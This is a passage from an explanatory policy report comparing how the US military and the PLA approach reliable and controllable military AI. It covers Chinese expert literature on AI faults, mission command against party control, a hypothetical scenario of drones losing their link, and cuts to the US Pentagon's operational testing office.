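| Reliability | Testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" within "explicit, well-defined uses" (2020); performance outside intended conditions as well (NSPM-11, 2026) | Testing of "safety, security, and robustness" within "explicit, well-defined use cases" (2021) | Countries should keep improving "security, reliability and manageability" (2021); need for a "quality control system" (2025) |
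| Stopping a system | Ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior (2020) | Ability to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" (2021) | "Efforts" to ensure "human suspension at any time" (2021); ban proposed only if a weapon that cannot be stopped has four other traits (2022) |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Directive 3000.09, 2023) | "Appropriate human-machine interaction" (2021) | Weapons "under human control" (2021, 2025), with humans bearing final responsibility |
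| Who is owed control | Commanders and operators; companies and adversaries must not be able to disable the system (NSPM-11, 2026) | Not specified; each ally runs its own weapons programs | "Human beings", to prevent "unauthorized actions" (2025); whose authorization counts is not specified |

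## How worried are Chinese defense experts about unreliable AI?

The PLA publishes no rules for reliable AI, but Chinese defense researchers write at length about AI's faults, mostly in Chinese-language journals that few foreigners read. The fullest study of these complaints, Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024), examined 130 articles published from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding military AI. Many of the authors doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for war. Their doubts contrast with a 2021 warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that the testing and ethical standards guiding the US military might not constrain China.

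### How the CSET study worked

Bresnick searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for titles and abstracts that paired AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", or AI with "weapon". Bresnick discarded irrelevant results, read the remaining 130 articles in full, and logged the concerns and recommendations in 59 of them.

People affiliated with the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles. Engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. More than three quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies.

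The search terms probably skewed the sample toward people who study nuclear strategy and therefore think about escalation. Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of weaknesses, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable, but an author can recommend better test standards without thinking that the present ones are bad. Of the 130 articles, 71 did not discuss obstacles. The study is therefore better evidence of which problems worry some experts than of how common such worry is.

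### What the authors distrust

The study groups doubts about trustworthy AI under six headings. The last column below counts the different articles its notes cite under each. The cited articles are examples, so the full numbers may be higher.

| Concern | Example from the articles | Articles cited |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | AI that nobody can explain is risky in nuclear command or early warning | 13 |
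| Reliability | Unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely | 5 |
| Predictability | Unpredictable systems will cause more accidents | 5 |
| Controllability | People may be unable to control AI completely | 2 |
| Robustness and security | Deliberately altered inputs can fool neural networks | 2 |
| Bias | Image recognition is especially prone to it | 1 |

Explainability matters for reliability because an officer who can't see why a recognition system flagged a truck can't judge whether the system will work in snow. Some authors expected such officers to distrust an AI's recommendations, while others feared they would rely on AI too much. Several wrote that current AI handles only narrow tasks with clear boundaries, and some thought it could not make value judgments or tell fighters from civilians.

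Chinese defense experts expected their country's AI systems to be brittle partly because of poor training data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it lacks combat data, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles. A recognition system trained on those exercises might learn to identify the PLA trucks playing the enemy rather than actual enemy vehicles. Real combat data would also be hard to label correctly because of deception. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it.

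The Chinese experts were fairly pessimistic about testing. They agreed it was essential but argued that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every scenario, and that trials were expensive and sometimes dangerous. They also complained that the PLA lacked testing standards. Some wanted standard datasets for judging AI-enabled missiles and special test sites for uncrewed equipment. Others wanted manufacturers to test each component before linking it to the rest, so a drone would have to pass alone and then as part of a swarm. Bresnick ranks the lack of standards and testing resources among the most serious obstacles to the PLA's plans.

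The experts' fears include attacks on civilians and on China's own forces, though the study discusses friendly fire only briefly and escalation at much greater length. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), Bresnick's later review of over 50 Chinese articles, found that almost every author who discussed AI and escalation expected AI to make a crisis harder to control. Like the *PLA Daily* in 2020, some feared that an AI race would push countries to field poorly tested systems. They added that a malfunction could then widen a conflict.

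This fear conflicts with much official Chinese thinking, which holds that China can control a military crisis and even benefit from it. PLA guidance from 2013 described measured escalation as a useful political tool. Experts gain little by contradicting this view, so their fear is probably sincere. But Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach.

### Have the worries grown?

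An earlier survey, Pollpeter and Kerrigan's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), found many of the same doubts. The report, written for the US research organization CNA, analyzed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, three quarters of them by PLA outlets. The Chinese writers thought that an enemy could disable AI by attacking its power supply, networks or command centers, that bad data could mislead it, and that it coped poorly with new situations. Most wanted people to keep some control over machines, but a minority expected machines to eventually replace people because future combat would be too fast and complex for them.

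*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* drew mostly on newspapers and Bresnick's CSET study on academic journals, so the CSET study's longer list of technical faults doesn't prove that worry had grown. The choice of search terms matters at least as much as the type of source. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* used the same database as Bresnick but searched for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. It found 140 from 1988 to 2022, which overwhelmingly urged China to adopt AI quickly and rarely advised caution. The two results are compatible because Bresnick chose to focus on articles that discussed obstacles. Even the writers Bresnick reviewed generally favored developing the technology, and most thought the United States was ahead.

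More recent Chinese writing is more specific about how AI fails. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, reviewed over 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. Chinese writers still complained about scarce data, particularly for underwater operations and air combat. They also worried about poorly trained users, hidden backdoors in software, and fake signals or videos that could deceive PLA systems. Researchers at a PLA logistics university listed the reliability of algorithms among the reasons AI could not yet optimize deliveries in the field.

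Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI, but most of the 16 journals they searched were technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and nuclear crises are unlikely to come up in a paper on missile guidance. Their result is therefore weak evidence that these fears had faded since Bresnick's sample. The fear of escalation persisted, at least among people who write about strategy. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, found that Chinese analysts still had relatively low trust in AI for nuclear command, partly because of unexplainable errors and unintended escalation. Two of the articles Yuan cites as evidence were published in December 2024 and February 2025, within the period that Wang and colleagues covered but in publications outside their list.

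*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) provides the best measure of change because it applies one method to one publication over many years. It searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number linking AI to training data or data quality rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. From 2018 to 2025, the number mentioning AI rose much more slowly, from 967 to 2,513, so the share of AI articles that discussed data roughly tripled, from 0.9% to 3.1%. Keyword counts measure attention rather than worry, but many of these articles were warnings. One described a model that might direct fire at secondary targets because its training data was skewed.

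Over the same years, the number of articles stating that a human commander has final authority rose from 45 to 153. This is weaker evidence of growing concern about control, because the number of articles on AI and command also roughly tripled. The newspaper was repeating an old position roughly in proportion to how often it covered the subject.

### Language models on the staff

Chinese experts have also begun to worry about using AI as an adviser. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarize intelligence reports and draft plans. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*, experts from the PLA and its Academy of Military Science want large models to plan missions autonomously and help commanders make decisions in complex conditions. A January 2026 article that Yuan cites treats generative AI as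 a core technology for supporting decisions.

Wang and colleagues report that many PLA researchers worry about hallucinations, in which a model presents invented information as fact. A staff officer who asks for a supply route, for example, might receive a convincing plan that relies on a nonexistent bridge. Others worry that AI will make mistakes no person would make, which users may miss because they are so hard to imagine. The Recorded Future report *Artificial Eyes* (2025) also found PLA media and researchers discussing the benefits and risks of generative AI in intelligence work.

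PLA writers also warn of "information cocoons", in which an AI keeps offering one kind of explanation and its users stop looking for others. This is a problem of control as much as reliability, because an officer who can reject every plan on the screen still cannot choose one that the software left out. Proposed remedies include standard training courses and displays that adapt to how uncertain a situation is. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College wants users to understand AI's limits and wants the PLA to decide who is accountable, since a model cannot take responsibility.

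### What published articles can show

Most of these authors may not know how well the PLA's best systems work. Many do not belong to the PLA, those who do may not have access to the relevant programs, and anyone with access would be unlikely to publish what they knew. Bresnick therefore makes no claim about whether the authors' perceptions are accurate or influential. The PLA also continued to buy AI systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024.

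Censorship makes it harder to interpret Chinese experts' silence on a topic. Lim found many *PLA Daily* articles about bad training data and others about falsified reports, but none explaining that political pressure might lead officers to file false reports, which would then corrupt the army's AI. The leadership knows that some units fabricate training results, because it warned against this in disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025. Military experts may have missed the connection, or censorship may have kept them from publishing it. Wang and colleagues face the same uncertainty about escalation, which PLA authors may discuss only in classified journals or leave to civilian specialists.

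Some of these worries may be about the US military's AI rather than China's. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* found that 90 of the 140 articles it reviewed mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. According to the CSET study's notes, both of its examples on robustness rely on an article by Zeng Zilin about how the US military is adopting AI. The warning that unreliable weapons could lead to war between great powers comes from an article about American militarization of AI. These writers may have been describing an American problem, or they may have used it to raise a Chinese one safely.

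Other experts who say that China is behind may believe it and also want a larger budget. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that the country's sensors were well below the best foreign ones, then called for an industrial policy to fund companies that develop sensor materials. Military authors can make a similar case by citing US ambitions. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that they cited American commissions and strategies as evidence that the US military wanted to dominate AI.

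Foreign readers can also overinterpret a single paper. A *South China Morning Post* report treated a Chinese journal article as evidence that PLA researchers had tested a "military AI" on commercial language models from Baidu and iFlytek. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that no such military AI existed and that the supposed experiments were ordinary prompts and answers.

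The best reason to take the articles seriously is that their authors were writing in Chinese for other specialists, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners about the PLA's weaknesses. They may still have exaggerated for a Chinese funder or copied from American papers, but the Dalian researchers had no obvious reason to invent or borrow a complaint about paper records. Specific complaints about Chinese practice are therefore the most credible part of this evidence, and general remarks about black boxes are the least credible.

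### Wrong, or likely to lose a war?

A military can object to unreliable AI because it harms people wrongly or because it helps the enemy win. The two motives often lead to the same decision, such as rejecting a drone that might attack its own side. They can lead to different decisions when an error harms only people outside that side. Suppose engineers could raise the share of military vehicles that the recognizer finds from 95% to 99%, but only by raising the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags from 1% to 2%. On the district's roads, it would find 4 more military vehicles and wrongly flag 99 more civilian ones. An officer who thought wrongful strikes immoral would refuse the change, while one who cared only about winning might accept it if missiles were plentiful.

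Chinese experts do make moral arguments. The writers surveyed by Pollpeter and Kerrigan shared Wu and Qiao's worries about remote fighting and accountability, and also feared that AI might kill indiscriminately, but they proposed only modest limits on military AI. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) found that one defining principle of the domestic debate was to replace universal ethics with a framework based on sovereignty. A Chinese author could therefore take ethics seriously without accepting the limits that other countries favor.

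In most of the articles, the concern is mainly practical. The main problems Wang and colleagues identified were poor data and algorithms, untrained users and new openings for the enemy, all of which would make the PLA fight worse. Even explicit calls for caution tend to be practical. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, two of the few skeptics in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, warned that adopting AI hastily could cause confusion and set back military modernization.

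The fear of escalation is also practical, but it is about avoiding a war that China did not choose. A Chinese or American weapon could start such a war even if it hit every target it was built to hit.

These articles discuss performance more than morality partly because researchers looked in engineering journals, which would have the same emphasis in any country. That emphasis is weak evidence of what Chinese officers privately believe. It is still good reason to expect the PLA to want tests against jamming, decoys and friendly fire. There is less reason to expect it to fund tests whose only benefit is to spare civilians on the other side.

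## Do mission command and party control create the same demand for controllable AI?

Even if a drone passes every test, someone must decide how much it may do without approval. Armies have long faced the same question about junior officers, and the American and Chinese answers differ. US and NATO doctrine favors mission command, in which commanders state their intent and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. The PLA works under party control, the Chinese Communist Party's absolute leadership of the armed forces through party committees and political officers. If each military expects roughly the same of its machines as of its officers, both could ask for controllable AI but mean different things by it.

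### Intent, initiative and trust

Mission command grew out of Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan was certain to hold after the first clash with the enemy's main force, so officers on the spot had to make tactical decisions. He warned that the advantage a commander hopes to gain by constantly intervening is "largely illusory".

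In the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the commander's intent is a brief paragraph giving the purpose of an operation, its key tasks and the conditions that should exist when it ends. Soldiers two levels below the commander should be able to remember the intent. Orders specify the result and leave the method to subordinates, who may improvise only in ways that serve the intent.

Within that limit, subordinates have a duty to take initiative. If they cannot reach their commander, they must depart from orders that no longer fit the situation, then report when they can. The Army's example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots blew US paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, without waiting to regroup, and German reports overestimated their numbers by as much as a factor of ten.

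This freedom depends on trust. In *AJP-01*, NATO's main statement of doctrine, the level of trust determines how freely subordinates may choose their main effort and the risks they take. The U.S. Army also considers training, shared understanding, and legal and ethical ambiguity. It expects tighter control for a river crossing, where many units must coordinate their movements, than for a pursuit. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they must still check on the subordinates they trust.

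### Two leaders in one unit

A PLA brigade has a commander and a political commissar of equal authority. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a paper from the US Army's training and transformation command (T2COM), explains how they share power. The commander handles tactics and operations, while the commissar handles political work, morale and discipline. The unit's party committee votes on major decisions, and both officers are supposed to accept the result. The commissar is the committee's secretary and the commander is its deputy secretary. A battle plan therefore starts with the staff and goes to the committee for review. The commissar then approves it for the Party, and the commander gives final approval. The commissar also reports on the commander's loyalty through a separate chain of political officers.

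In an emergency, either leader may act alone when time is short, and the committee reviews the decision afterwards, according to T2COM. War on the Rocks gave a slightly different account in 2015, in which only commanders could in theory make immediate tactical decisions. It added that nobody had tested the shared system in fast-moving modern combat. Larry Wortzel, a former US military attaché in Beijing, told The Washington Times (2025) that dual command may hinder rapid decisions with AI. That worry is reasonable for decisions that need a vote, but less so for a drone already in the air under an approved plan.

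The PLA also doubts its officers' ability. It uses the slogan "five incapables" to criticize commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Air University's *The Human Dimension of the PLA* interprets the slogan as institutional distrust of commanders' ability to carry out mission command. That interpretation makes sense because an officer who can't understand the intent or handle surprises can't safely improvise. But the slogan is about competence, not the loyalty covered in the commissar's reports. An AI adviser might help an incompetent officer, but a disloyal one could misuse it.

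Some Chinese researchers want mission command anyway. They see it as a way to cope with large volumes of battlefield data and faster decisions, according to a summary by Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) of their RAND study *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?* The summary predicts that the PLA will adopt it unevenly because Beijing prefers central control. Defense News' *China’s military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) says it has appeared so far in special operations forces and on warships in distant waters. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the outlet that Chinese advocates of mission command would promise decentralized execution with strong Party control "when it matters". *China’s Command Revolution* similarly describes a system that can be centrally controlled and still allow more initiative, within limits.

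### What each tradition should want from a machine

An army that practices mission command should want a machine that stays within the commander's intent when out of contact. At a minimum, the machine must obey limits on area, time and type of target. Ideally, it would also detect when its orders no longer served their purpose. A drone sent to destroy a bridge so that enemy tanks cannot cross should leave the bridge alone if the tanks have already crossed and friendly troops now need it. An officer could work this out from a paragraph explaining the commander's intent. The drone would need to be given the purpose, detect the change and draw the right conclusion, which is much harder to test than whether it can find a bridge.

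Party control creates a demand for a machine that never acts outside its orders and that superiors can monitor. The Party would likely want a record of who authorized each attack, and locks that prevent a local officer from giving the machine a new mission. It would likely care less whether the machine understands the purpose of an order, since a machine that acts on its own interpretation of that purpose is harder for superiors to predict.

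An army that uses mission command and an army under party control would both want a drone that stops at the edge of its assigned area. They would differ most when no orders arrive. Subordinates under mission command carry on toward the commander's intent, while those under party control can carry out the plan the party committee approved but have less authority to change it.

The two approaches also require different evidence of reliability. A US commander trusts a lieutenant partly because they have trained together, and the nearest equivalent for a machine is testing under realistic conditions. The less anyone plans to supervise a drone, the more testing it needs against snow, decoys and jamming. A military that plans to supervise constantly may think it can test less and rely on radio links, displays and logs. That would be a mistake if the enemy can jam the links, because the drone would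 then operate unsupervised in conditions the testers had neglected.

### Can the PLA reconcile autonomy with the Party?

Metcalf argues that the PLA's overriding problem with military AI is how to gain the benefits of autonomy while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. The PLA treats military ethics as a political subject in which right conduct follows from the Party's guidance. But the operator of an autonomous weapon must at some point hand control to the AI, which Metcalf considers unacceptable under current PLA doctrine. He therefore expects the PLA to use AI to improve existing weapons in the near term rather than field fully autonomous ones. He would be surprised, however, if the PLA did not field them once it was satisfied that it had solved the control problem, whatever China says in public.

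The claim about doctrine is the weakest part of the argument. Metcalf cites no document for it. The claim also cannot cover every loss of control, since a soldier who fires a homing missile that cannot be recalled has given up control too. The PLA might object to letting a machine choose its target but accept that the machine cannot be recalled. If so, party control is easier to reconcile with autonomous weapons than Metcalf suggests, because a committee could approve a list of targets before launch.

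Metcalf also found that none of the Chinese sources he examined on military AI ethics discussed the Party. They covered accountability, civilian deaths and keeping control of machines, much as Western sources do. He suggests that the Party's role may be implicit, which is plausible in an army whose members already know that the Party is in charge. But if mentioning the Party would support the thesis and omitting it is also compatible with the thesis, these articles cannot test it, and the writers may have been worried only about machines that fail.

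Lim's study of the *PLA Daily* found the same pattern in a larger sample. When the newspaper defended human command over AI, it appealed to the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command more than 20 times as often as to party control. It usually argued that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war, which is close to the US Army's rule that commanders cannot delegate responsibility. Lim cautions that professional language can also serve political ends in the PLA, so the ratio does not establish why the newspaper makes these arguments.

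The PLA's institutions are therefore the best support for Metcalf's thesis. An army that requires a party committee to vote on major decisions and has a second officer report on the commander's loyalty has a strong reason to dislike weapons that decide for themselves.

### The argument that machines are more obedient

The same distrust of officers could instead make the Party favor AI. A machine has no faction or career, takes no bribes, and does not refuse orders out of fear or conscience. Nouwens (2025) suggests in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if corruption persists in the PLA's senior ranks, its leaders could turn to AI-enabled command and control to overcome potential disloyalty. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul made a related argument in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. As Lim summarizes it, China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command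 and may use AI decision support to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

The most ambitious version of AI-assisted command is a "command brain", a system that would help run a battle from headquarters. According to Nouwens, PLA researchers regard it as the next major development but a distant one. Better simulations would train officers who have never fought a war and would produce data for the eventual system. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes a more modest expectation, that AI and human officers will share command decisions and make up for each other's weaknesses.

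AI at headquarters could strengthen central control without replacing commanders. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) argues that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions rather than delegate them, and that senior leaders could use it to monitor operations in detail. This is modest evidence, because the short article quotes no passage from the textbook on this point. But the idea fits the PLA habit of "skip-echelon" command, in which senior leaders bypass intermediate headquarters and give orders directly to lower units. Software that let a general see every company on one screen would make this much easier.

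However, a drone obeys whoever has valid access to it, whether or not that person is loyal to the Party. A disloyal colonel with the right password would have a unit that carried out any order he gave, whereas human soldiers might refuse to join a mutiny. Because political education cannot make a drone loyal, the Party would have to control the passwords, the software updates and the engineers as closely as it now controls the officers.

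A machine with no disloyal motives can still take the wrong action. The recognizer described earlier never disobeys, yet it wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles. Using obedient machines would therefore give the Party a stronger reason to want reliability, because fewer people would be in a position to notice an error. Nouwens lists political risk, bias, poor reliability and a lack of trustworthy data among the obstacles to AI-enabled command.

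Political requirements could make the reliability problem worse. Mayer expects that the Party might embed ideological filters in military AI systems so that the systems' recommendations do not undermine official narratives. If a filter kept the command brain from predicting that a favored plan would fail, the system would be militarily unreliable even though it met the Party's political requirements.

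One laboratory project suggests that the PLA is interested in an AI commander but wary of giving it power. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that a team at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College gave an AI supreme command in large computer war games. The AI imitates the experience, thinking and flaws of human commanders. It must stay in the laboratory because only the Party's Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA. According to Chen, drones and robotic dogs at the front are gaining more freedom to move and fire, while people keep authority at headquarters.

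That division does not fit either prediction very well. Metcalf's argument implies that the tightest limits would be on weapons that choose when to fire, while the argument for obedient machines implies that AI would gain authority at headquarters. A newspaper account of one project can't settle the matter, but it suggests that the Party may care more about who starts and directs a war than about who, or what, selects each target.

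### What the purges change

President Xi Jinping has removed most of the PLA's top leaders. The Central Military Commission formerly had seven members. On 28 August 2026 China removed two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, from the state commission, which left only Xi and one other active member, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that five seats were still empty after the Party expelled 33 people on 29 October. The other remaining member, Zhang Shengmin, has led the purges and never commanded troops in the field. The Party promoted him to its Politburo in November, according to *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026).

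The purges fit both predictions. A leader who dismisses experienced generals to secure control may be equally unwilling to let a weapon act by itself, as Metcalf's argument implies. But that leader also needs something to replace the generals' judgment. The purges confirm that Xi distrusts senior officers, which is a premise of both arguments, but they are weak evidence of whether he trusts machines more.

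Gaps in the PLA's leadership affect how well either policy could work. Lim writes that a two-member commission cannot function as a party committee, and cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent occupants. Close supervision of AI requires superiors with the time and knowledge to do it. With so many acting commanders, a drone unit might struggle to get a decision even if its radio worked.

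False reports from officers frightened by the purges would badly mislead a command brain, which uses such reports to assess which brigades can fight. Lim expects much less harm to systems that rely on sensors, such as camera-based image recognition. The Party's distrust of officers therefore creates the most demand for AI at headquarters, where that distrust is also most likely to corrupt the data.

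### How AI could weaken mission command

American practice has never fully matched the doctrine either. General Townsend, quoted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because of the gap between how it should work and how it does. The Army rewrote its doctrine partly to close that gap. Defense News mentions frequent concerns that US commanders still micromanage.

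AI makes it easier for generals to intervene in their subordinates' decisions. A general who once waited an hour for a report can now see a platoon's drone video and the software's suggested targets. He may believe he understands the situation better than the lieutenant and approve or reject each strike himself. This could prevent some errors, but Moltke's objection would still apply. A general who does the lieutenant's job has less time for his own, and the lieutenant learns to wait for instructions. If jamming then cuts the link, the unit has to act without the general after losing the habit of deciding for itself.

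The same tools could help junior leaders instead. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a scene in which AI alerts a Ukrainian leader named Shevchenko that heat signatures in a ravine may indicate an artillery staging point. Shevchenko requests a strike without waiting for analysts at headquarters, who are still studying the wider battlefield. AI can speed up local decisions in this way, but the danger is that Shevchenko is acting on a possibility that the people with the fullest information have not checked.

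Mission command can also become an excuse for loose control. A commander might order a swarm to "destroy enemy armor in the district", treat that as a sufficient statement of intent, and blame the software when it attacks tractors. The doctrine doesn't permit this, since the commander remains responsible and must supervise. But officers have stretched the idea before. Under the Army's earlier doctrine, senior leaders expected to keep considerable control while subordinates claimed autonomy as "disciplined initiative", according to Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*. Vague intent does more harm when the subordinate is a machine, because a drone cannot ask its commander what the order means.

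Some critics think NATO's version of mission command delegates too little. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* argues that NATO's definition, which combines central intent with decentralized execution, encourages a top-down reading in which subordinates only carry out plans. On that reading, mission command resembles what Chinese advocates of decentralized execution propose.

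### Eight drones lose their link

Suppose a battalion sends eight armed drones to find and destroy rocket launchers and their supply trucks. An operator is supposed to approve each target. Jamming cuts the drones' link to the operator as they reach the search area, 20 minutes after launch. They have enough power to stay for 20 minutes and still fly home. Before launch, the battalion gave them one of three standing orders in case they lost the link: continue the search and attack, hold by circling without attacking until the link returns, or return to base.

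The area contains 10 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones. The recognizer described earlier would flag 9.5 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones on average. If the drones continue and each attacks a different flagged vehicle at random, about 1.4 of the eight attacks will hit civilian vehicles. With a working link and an operator who catches two thirds of the wrong flags, the figure would be about 0.5. In this case, roughly one more civilian vehicle would therefore be hit if the drones continued without the operator.

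The other two orders also have drawbacks. Drones that circle are easy to shoot down, and the enemy can defeat the attack by jamming for 20 minutes. If the drones return at once, the battalion gets them back, but the enemy can defeat the attack with only a moment of jamming.

Mission command seems to favor letting the drones continue, since a platoon out of contact would be expected to pursue the commander's intent. But a platoon earns that freedom through training and trust, and a commander who had never tested the drones under jamming would have no basis for giving it to them. US policy is also stricter with machines than with lieutenants. Because the operator has not yet selected any targets, drones that continued would be acting as autonomous weapons, which would require senior approval under Directive 3000.09. Mission command's most distinctive prediction is therefore that the battalion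 commander should be the one who chooses the standing order, to suit the mission and within the limits that policy sets.

If Metcalf is right, the Party would have the drones hold or return, because letting them continue would hand control to the AI. China's 2021 call for "human suspension at any time" also suggests this. But if the Party trusts machines more than officers, it may prefer that the drones continue, provided they attack only what the approved plan covers. It could even consider them safer than a platoon out of contact, which might surrender, desert or make a new plan.

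| Standing order | Mission command | Party control, if Metcalf is right | Party control, if the Party prefers machines to officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | If tests justify trust and policy allows it | Unlikely | Likely, within the approved plan |
| Hold | If the link may soon return | Likely | If superiors want to confirm the targets |
| Return | If the drones have not earned trust | Likely | Unlikely, unless the plan has lapsed |

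Mission command and party control also differ when the drones find a better target than a launcher, such as an undefended fuel convoy. A human platoon under mission command should attack the convoy if that better serves the commander's intent. Party control would discourage the change of target, whether a person or a machine proposed it. US policy would also forbid the drones to switch targets unless their approval covered such convoys. The two militaries may therefore differ less in the freedom they give machines to change targets than in the freedom they give officers.

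The standing order in a captured drone would be weak evidence of which prediction is right, because cheap attack drones often cannot return and their designers may choose "continue" for nonpolitical reasons. Knowing who can change the setting would be better evidence. If PLA battalion commanders could freely choose among all three orders, party control would matter less to AI than either Chinese prediction assumes. If a higher headquarters had locked similar reusable drones to "return", that would support Metcalf's argument, while a lock on "continue" would support the argument for obedient machines. Exercise records would also help, especially if they showed whether superiors praised or punished a unit whose drones kept attacking under jamming. The same test applies to the United States, where mission command would mean little for AI if generals routinely overrode the settings their battalions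 had chosen.

The limited public evidence suggests that the PLA's answer will vary by level of command and type of force. In Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey, most Chinese writers expected people to command at the strategic level but to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level, which could allow those machines to continue a mission. Defense News reports that even if the PLA partly adopted mission command, its nuclear, space and cyber forces would probably remain under tight control. A special operations team might therefore let its drones continue in conditions where a nuclear missile unit would order its drones to return.

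## Does the US military practice the principles it publishes?

Standing orders for armed drones are mostly secret, so outsiders need other evidence of whether a military follows its principles. The principles themselves prove little, because a military that ignores them can publish them as cheaply as one that follows them. Suppose that 95% of militaries that take reliability seriously publish AI principles, and that 85% of the others do too. An observer who started out evenly divided about a particular military would become only 53% confident that it was serious after learning that it had published some. If 80% of the serious militaries but only 20% of the others paid for independent testing, learning that it did so would raise the observer's confidence to 80%. (The percentages are invented.)

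### Signs that cost something

The best evidence is therefore something a military would be unlikely to pay for if it didn't care about reliability. The table lists six examples, none conclusive.

| Sign | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff for testing | Funds that could buy weapons | Testers may lack the power to stop a program |
| Delaying or canceling a system that fails | Time, money already spent, embarrassment | Officials may cancel a system to save money and blame the tests |
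| Reporting incidents | Blame for those involved, clues for the enemy | Units report only the failures they notice |
| Limits on use in the field | Missions forgone | Units under pressure may ignore the limits |
| Independent review | Control over bad news | Reviewers may lack access or expertise |
| Published results | Enemies and critics learn the weaknesses | Secrecy hides good results as well as bad ones |

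The United States has acted on poor test results before. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, partly in response to scandals that included the malfunctions of M16 rifles in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun. The office oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so generals who want a weapon cannot easily hide a bad result. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York after it again performed badly in tests.

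### The cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memorandum, the Defense Department's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support and put its senior civilian leaders on leave. He wrote that the office performed redundant functions that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

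The office had 126 authorized civilian positions before the order, according to GAO figures cited in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 positions before the cuts, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some of the positions it lost. The list probably leaves out some of the original positions, since its total before the cuts is below 126.

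The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programs per civilian position still rose from about two to nearly six immediately after the staff cuts. It would have been about four in January if the number of programs had stayed the same. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that some of the remaining staff had to take on programs in unfamiliar fields. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" but also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, according to its summary.

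GAO found that the military services may be using fast-track acquisition routes to avoid operational testing. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the main fast track, known as the middle tier of acquisition. The finding is especially relevant to AI because new drones and software, which can be prototyped quickly, are natural candidates for such a route.

The department then asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two thirds. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Defense Department's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), its research and testing budget.

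| | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire test and evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Operational test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
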